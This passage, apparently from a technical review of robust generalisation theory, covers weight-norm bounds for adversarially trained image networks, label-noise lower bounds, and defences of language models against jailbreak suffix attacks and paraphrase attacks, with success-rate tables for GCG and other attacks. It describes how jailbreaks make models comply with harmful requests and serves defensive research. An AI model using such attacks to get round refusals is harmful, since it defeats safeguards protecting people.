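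Larger weight norms could explain part of why the adversarially trained VGG-19 has a generalisation gap of 26.34 points on clean images, compared with 10.45 for the ordinary one. But the adversarially trained network's gap rises to 58.90 points on attacked images, and the norms cannot account for this increase because the weights are identical in both tests.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this second increase to the other factors in the bound, which are larger for robust learning than for ordinary learning. Most of that difference, however, is the width h, a factor in their robust bound but not in the ordinary bound they chose for comparison, which has a different proof. Setting r = 0 in their own bound gives an ordinary bound that also contains h, and the two then differ by only 3%. The 2024 result has no separate factor for width, which also suggests that h comes from the proof. The margin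 remains a possible explanation, because an attack lowers it on every image, as in the linear case.

Experiments with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, give some further support to the role of norms. Adding the penalty reduced both the norm product and the robust gap, but not in proportion. Across VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks trained with and without weight decay, the norm products spanned several orders of magnitude, while the gaps stayed between roughly 58 and 70 percentage points.

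Stronger weight decay reduced the gap further, partly by making the network worse at its training task. At the strongest setting, VGG-16 misclassified 90% of both the training and the test images, no better than guessing among ten classes. The smallest norm product that adversarial training reached in this experiment was 6.0 trillion, about three times the value for ordinary training.

These comparisons cover only ordinary training and a training radius of 8 grey levels, so they do not show whether the norms grow steadily between 2 and 8 grey levels. The norms would have to do so to explain the changes in robust overfitting over that range. An experiment could test this by training the same architecture at each radius to the same robust training error, then comparing norms, margins and gaps.

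### The bounds are vacuous for real networks

Xiao and colleagues report bounds above one billion for VGG networks on CIFAR-10, although a risk cannot exceed 1. The bounds are this large because of the norm product, whose smallest value for VGG-16 is 6.0 trillion. Dividing that by the square root of the 50,000 training images gives about 27 billion, before including the factors for width, depth and input dimension. Dividing by the margin, which was roughly 4 to 8 for their networks, makes little difference.

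The 2026 bound on the complexity can be too large to be useful even when the weights are small. Take a much smaller network for a two-class problem, with 3,072 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, where both layers have norm 1. At a maximum-norm radius of 8 grey levels and with 50,000 images, the full bound, including its constant of 24, is about 4,550. Reducing it to 1 would take about a trillion images. The proof covers all the weights, and even this small network has 307,300 of them, six times the number of images.

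Norm-based bounds for ordinary deep learning also fail to give a useful guarantee, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, so this failure is little evidence about the attacker. The bounds establish that the generalisation gap shrinks with more data for any fixed limit on the norms, even with infinitely many perturbations. But they cannot predict the robust accuracy of a particular network, and comparing two vacuous bounds gives only weak evidence about which network will generalise better.

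### Fitting noisy labels forces a gap

Other work proves that a gap must exist under certain conditions, starting from the law of robustness that Bubeck and Sellke published in 2021. A network that fits noisy labels must change its output quickly between nearby inputs unless it has very many parameters. For many distributions, keeping the rate of change moderate takes on the order of m · D parameters, or about 150 million for CIFAR-10 if one ignores constants.

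*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects this law to the robust generalisation gap. It uses the squared loss, labels between −1 and 1, and Euclidean balls of radius r. Let σ² be the error that no predictor can avoid because the labels are noisy, and let L be the network's Lipschitz constant, its greatest rate of change.

1. On new data, the expected loss without an attacker is at least σ². An attacker can only increase it, so the robust risk is also at least σ².
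2. On the training data, moving an input by up to r changes the output by at most L · r. If the average clean training loss is t, the average worst-case training loss is therefore at most (√t + L · r)².
3. Subtracting gives a lower bound on the gap:

robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√t + L · r)²

Suppose the correct labels are +1 and −1, and a random 10% of them are flipped. Then σ² = 4 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.36. If the network fits all the training labels exactly, t = 0. With L fixed at 1, the guaranteed gap is:

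| Radius r | Minimum robust risk | Maximum worst-case training loss | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |

A larger radius r gives the attacker more room to increase the training loss, which raises the upper limit in step 2. The lower limit in step 1 stays at σ² because it excludes any damage the attacker does on new data, so the guaranteed gap shrinks. The actual gap may still grow, because the actual robust risk also rises with r or stays the same.

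A network cannot always keep L fixed while it fits the labels. If two training inputs with labels +1 and −1 are a distance Δ apart, fitting both exactly requires L to be at least 2/Δ. In the example with 10% flipped labels, the guaranteed gap is then positive only for radii below 0.3Δ. At larger radii, an attacker may also cause large losses on the training data, so a gap is no longer guaranteed.

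More and colleagues then ask how large the Lipschitz constant L must be for a network to fit noisy labels. Considering all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, they find that L must grow at least in proportion to m^(1/D), the same rate as without an attacker. This rate is extremely slow for images, since with D = 3,072, doubling the number of training images raises m^(1/D) by only 0.02%.

For functions with a small robust loss on new data, the lower limit on L does depend on the radius r, and a larger radius makes it weaker. But these functions also satisfy the conditions of the same theorem at radius zero, where the limit is stronger. The dependence on r therefore comes from how the proof uses the gap, and does not show that a network facing a stronger attacker can fit noisy labels with a smaller L.

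The amount of label noise also limits how much this result can explain. If 1% of the labels were wrong, σ² would be about 0.04, while the loss can be as high as 4. An adversarially trained network can have a large gap on data with almost no wrong labels, because an attacker can cause errors on new images even when their labels are correct.

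## Language models attacked through added or reworded text

An attacker can change a pixel by one grey level but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount, so researchers measure perturbation sets for text differently. One measure is the maximum length of text that an attacker may append. Another is the maximum distance between a paraphrase and the original, measured with a second language model.

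### Suffix length as a measure of size

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak attack alters the prompt so that the model complies. In a suffix attack, the attacker leaves the request unchanged and appends up to M tokens. If k is the number of possible suffixes and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, each additional token adds about 15 to log2 k, so log2 k is about 299 for 20 tokens and 1,796 for 120. The O(d log k) bound for finite lists therefore grows in proportion to M.

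Adversarial training on long suffixes takes a lot of time and memory, because the developer has to search for a damaging suffix at every step. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, conclude that short ones can be enough: training on lengths of order √M protects against suffixes of length of order M. (Tolerant learners do the opposite and train on larger sets than the attacker's.)

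### A linear transformer that learns from its prompt

The theory replaces the language model with a linear transformer, a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step. Its prompt contains N worked examples (x_i, y_i) and a query x. Each x_i has D coordinates, and y_i = v·x_i for a vector v that changes from prompt to prompt. The model must use the examples to predict v·x, with its weights fixed.

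The attacker appends M examples with correct labels, but shifts each of their inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to r. This limit matters because earlier work showed that an attacker who can shift one example by any distance can produce any prediction. The loss is half the squared error under the worst shifts.

After training, the model's prediction is

(1/(N + M)) · (sum over all examples of y_i x_i) · Ax

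where A is a matrix learned in training. If the coordinates of the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, A only multiplies the query by a number a. The square root then arises in three steps.

1. The attacker shifts every appended example in the direction that moves the prediction most. The M effects add up, so the prediction moves by an amount proportional to aM/(N + M), and the squared error contains a term proportional to a²M²/(N + M)².
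2. Training against suffixes of length M_train adds this term to the objective, which penalises large values of a. When the penalty dominates, the best a is roughly proportional to 1/M_train² for a fixed N.
3. At test time, the attack contributes a²M_test², which is proportional to M_test²/M_train⁴. This is the fourth power of √M_test/M_train.

For suffix lengths of at most order N and a radius r of order √D, the full bound on the robust risk is

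O(D) + O(D²/N) + O(N² · M_test²/M_train⁴)

If the attacker's suffix has length M_test = 100, a training suffix of length M_train = 10 gives a ratio √M_test/M_train of 1. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix only has to double, to 20, to keep the ratio at 1.

### How much the bound guarantees

The last term can still be large at a ratio of 1 because of the factor N². With N = 100, the term is 10,000, ignoring constants. It falls to 1 only when M_train reaches √(N · M_test). For M_test = 100, this is 100, the same length as the attack. The square root describes only how fast the training length must grow with the attack length when N is fixed, so it does not show that a training length of 10 makes the error small.

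Fu and colleagues also give a more exact formula, and the table shows its results for N = 100, M_test = 100, D = 10 and r = √10.

| Training length | Multiplier a | Bound on robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 443 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 314 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 160 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 55 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 24 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 21 |

On clean prompts, the model's average prediction is about *a* times the correct value, where *a* is the multiplier. A model trained at length 100 therefore becomes robust by predicting close to zero, whatever examples the prompt contains. A model that always predicts zero cannot be attacked and has a robust risk of only 5. Because the proof discards a negative term, the bound never falls below 20, so it cannot show that training produces a better model than one that always predicts zero.

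The theory also assumes unlimited training prompts, so the sample size m does not appear in the bound. The result concerns a difference between the training and test perturbation sets, which is separate from the robust generalisation gap.

### Tests on five language models

Fu and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all released between 2023 and 2024. They trained each model against GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for suffixes, with suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens. They then attacked each model on 100 harmful requests, using suffixes of eight lengths from 5 to 120 tokens. An attack counted as successful if a judge model classified at least one of ten responses as harmful.

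For GCG, the correlation between the success rate and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 on all five models. For attacks that the models had not met in training, it was often weak or absent:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GCQ | 0.0 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| AutoDAN | −0.12 | 0.16 |

The values for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN are low because training reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero in most cases, which left little variation to correlate. For BEAST and GCQ, Fu and colleagues suggest that training against a single attack may not generalise well to others.

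A larger model, Vicuna-13B, shows the effect of length most clearly. These are the success rates of GCG:

| Training length | 5 test tokens | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 11% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| 20 | 12% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

Training on suffixes of length 5 fails against long suffixes, but training at length 20 still works against suffixes six times as long. In the bottom row, attack success does not rise with suffix length, although the ratio increases fivefold. Robust risk cannot fall when a perturbation set grows, but each attack used suffixes of a fixed length, so the sets are not nested. The search can also miss successful suffixes, and with 100 requests, differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

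Across both training lengths and all eight test lengths for Vicuna-13B, attack success has a correlation of 0.97 with √M_test/M_train and 0.90 with the plain ratio M_test/M_train, so the high correlation does not establish that the square root is needed. A sharper test would check whether attacks succeed equally often for pairs of training and test lengths with the same √M_test/M_train, such as 5 and 25, 10 and 100, and 20 and 400.

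Training on shorter suffixes saves a moderate amount of time. Adversarial training of Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours at suffix length 20 and 20.4 hours at length 50. Training on longer suffixes did not consistently help against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-7B was 84% without adversarial training, 42% after training at length 20, and 55% after training at length 50.

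### What the linear model leaves out

A real language model has many nonlinear layers and produces text rather than a number. The attacker in the theory moves points within a ball to cause a large error, while a real attacker chooses tokens from a vocabulary to get a particular kind of harmful answer. Fu and colleagues connect token replacement to movement within a ball by representing each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so replacing one token with another is a move of length √2.

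The theory also requires suffixes of at most order N, so that they do not dominate the original prompt. Harmful requests in such tests are often a sentence or two long, so a 120-token suffix can be several times longer than the request.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the theory of which attacks a training set covers. It studies training that shifts the vectors representing tokens, which is much faster than searching for actual suffixes. For a similar linear transformer, the paper's bound on the robust risk falls as the training radius grows, and also depends on how unevenly the model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, stretches different directions. Penalising this unevenness improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in experiments with six language models and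 six attacks.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) analyses a small trained correction to a model's internal states at the last positions of a prompt. Correcting the last position alone is generally insufficient, because information from earlier attacked positions still reaches it. The guarantee covers an attack only if every attacked position lies inside the window used in training, so it does not extend to suffixes longer than those in training. This does not contradict the √M result, which concerns a different defence.

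### A budget for paraphrases

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, define the perturbation set U(x) for rewording a text x as all texts whose vectors under a reference embedding model lie within distance r of the vector for x. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, ideally so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. The vectors have length 1, so r = 0.5 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.875.

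The target classifier has its own internal representation z of the text, with D coordinates, and predicts the sign of w·z + b. An attacker looks for rewordings that barely move the reference vector but move this score a long way. If small changes have approximately linear effects on both models, the largest possible change in the score is

r · √(w·Sw)

where the matrix S records how far paraphrases within a budget of 1 can move z in each direction. This has the same form as the r‖w‖* penalty for linear classifiers, except that S differs from text to text.

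Suppose there are two independent ways to reword a sentence. One unit of either moves the reference vector by 1, and changes the score by 3 for the first and 4 for the second. The best combination changes the score by 5 per unit of budget, so a score of 1 can change sign once the budget r exceeds 0.2. If the reference model is only half as sensitive to the second kind of rewording, the attacker can use twice as much of it within the same budget. The score then changes by √(3² + 8²), or about 8.5, per unit, and a budget of 0.12 is enough to change its sign.

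### Attackability as a yes-or-no property

A text is attackable if the budget allows the score to change sign, that is, if

|w·z + b| < r · √(w·Sw)

This property corresponds to the prediction-change definition of a successful attack. Estimating how common it is from a sample requires the VC dimension of the class of all these yes-or-no functions when w, b and r may depend on that sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari first bound this VC dimension as follows.

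1. Square both sides, which turns the condition into (w·z + b)² − r² w·Sw < 0.
2. Expand the left side into a weighted sum of a constant, the D coordinates of z, their D(D + 1)/2 distinct products and the D(D + 1)/2 distinct entries of S.
3. These are (D + 1)² quantities in all, so the condition defines a halfspace through the origin in (D + 1)² dimensions. The VC dimension is at most (D + 1)².

They call this bound conservative because it treats all (D + 1)² weights as free, although the D + 2 numbers in w, b and r determine them. Applying a theorem about polynomial inequalities to those D + 2 numbers gives an upper bound of about 12.9 · (D + 2). For D = 768, this lowers the bound from 591,361 to about 9,900. Neither bound depends on the size of the budget, just as the VC dimension of halfspaces under norm-ball attacks is the same at every radius.

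The budget does appear in their margin bounds, which use the true label y. The adjusted margin is the ordinary margin minus the largest displacement that the budget allows:

y(w·z + b) − r · √(w·Sw)

In the second version of the example, a correctly classified sentence with a score of 1 has an adjusted margin of 0.15 at r = 0.1 and a slightly negative one at r = 0.12. The bound on the robust risk is the share of training texts with an adjusted margin of at most ρ, plus complexity terms. A larger budget lowers the adjusted margins and also adds a complexity term proportional to

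r · W · √T / (ρ√m)

where W limits the length of w and T limits the total sensitivity of the representation over all directions. These guarantees hold for the linear approximation, so they carry over to actual paraphrases only if the approximation is good.

### A test on financial sentences

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested their analysis on FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial text, using 190 sentences that it labelled correctly. Their index is the smallest budget at which the linear approximation predicts a change of label. Given one sentence with a successful paraphrase and one without, the index ranked them correctly about 91% of the time at a typical budget. Among sentences whose label changed, the index's rank correlation with the smallest successful budget was 0.58.

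The index was much less accurate at estimating how many sentences are attackable. At the largest budgets, the linear approximation put the share at 97%, but the best search found successful paraphrases for only 39% of sentences. The gap arises partly because the search examined at most 40 candidates per sentence, and partly because the approximation overstates how far the score moves. Some of the paper's simpler upper bounds on the attackable share were close to vacuous over most of the range.

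### When rewording changes the meaning

A reference embedding model makes U(x) well defined, but texts with nearby vectors can differ in meaning. For example, "Profit rose from 3 million to 5 million" and "Profit fell from 5 million to 3 million" report opposite changes but share nearly all their words, so a reference model might place them close together. The robust loss would then count an error when a classifier correctly changes its label for the second sentence. Reducing r excludes some of these cases, but also excludes paraphrases that use very different words.

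A reference model may also be insensitive to some changes. If it were insensitive to the word "not", an attacker could insert that word without using any of the budget. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that the local problem has no finite solution when such a change moves the target's representation. Their theorems assume that the reference model is sensitive to every change, and their experiments add a small artificial penalty to every direction.

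"Admissible" therefore has a precise meaning only relative to a chosen reference model. The general bounds for voting learners apply to any such set, but if the set includes texts whose meaning has changed, the lowest achievable robust risk may be high for reasons unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses. Similarity filtering alone cannot exclude changes of meaning from the FinBERT test either, so some of the 39% may be cases where the new label is correct. People would have to compare each successful paraphrase with its original to identify those cases.

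The suffix experiments partly avoid this difficulty because the judge model assesses the responses. If a suffix turns a harmful request into a harmless one and the model gives a harmless answer, the attack does not count as successful. Success depends on whether the output is wrong for the altered input, as in the error-region definition. The reliability of the measured success rate therefore depends on the judge's accuracy.
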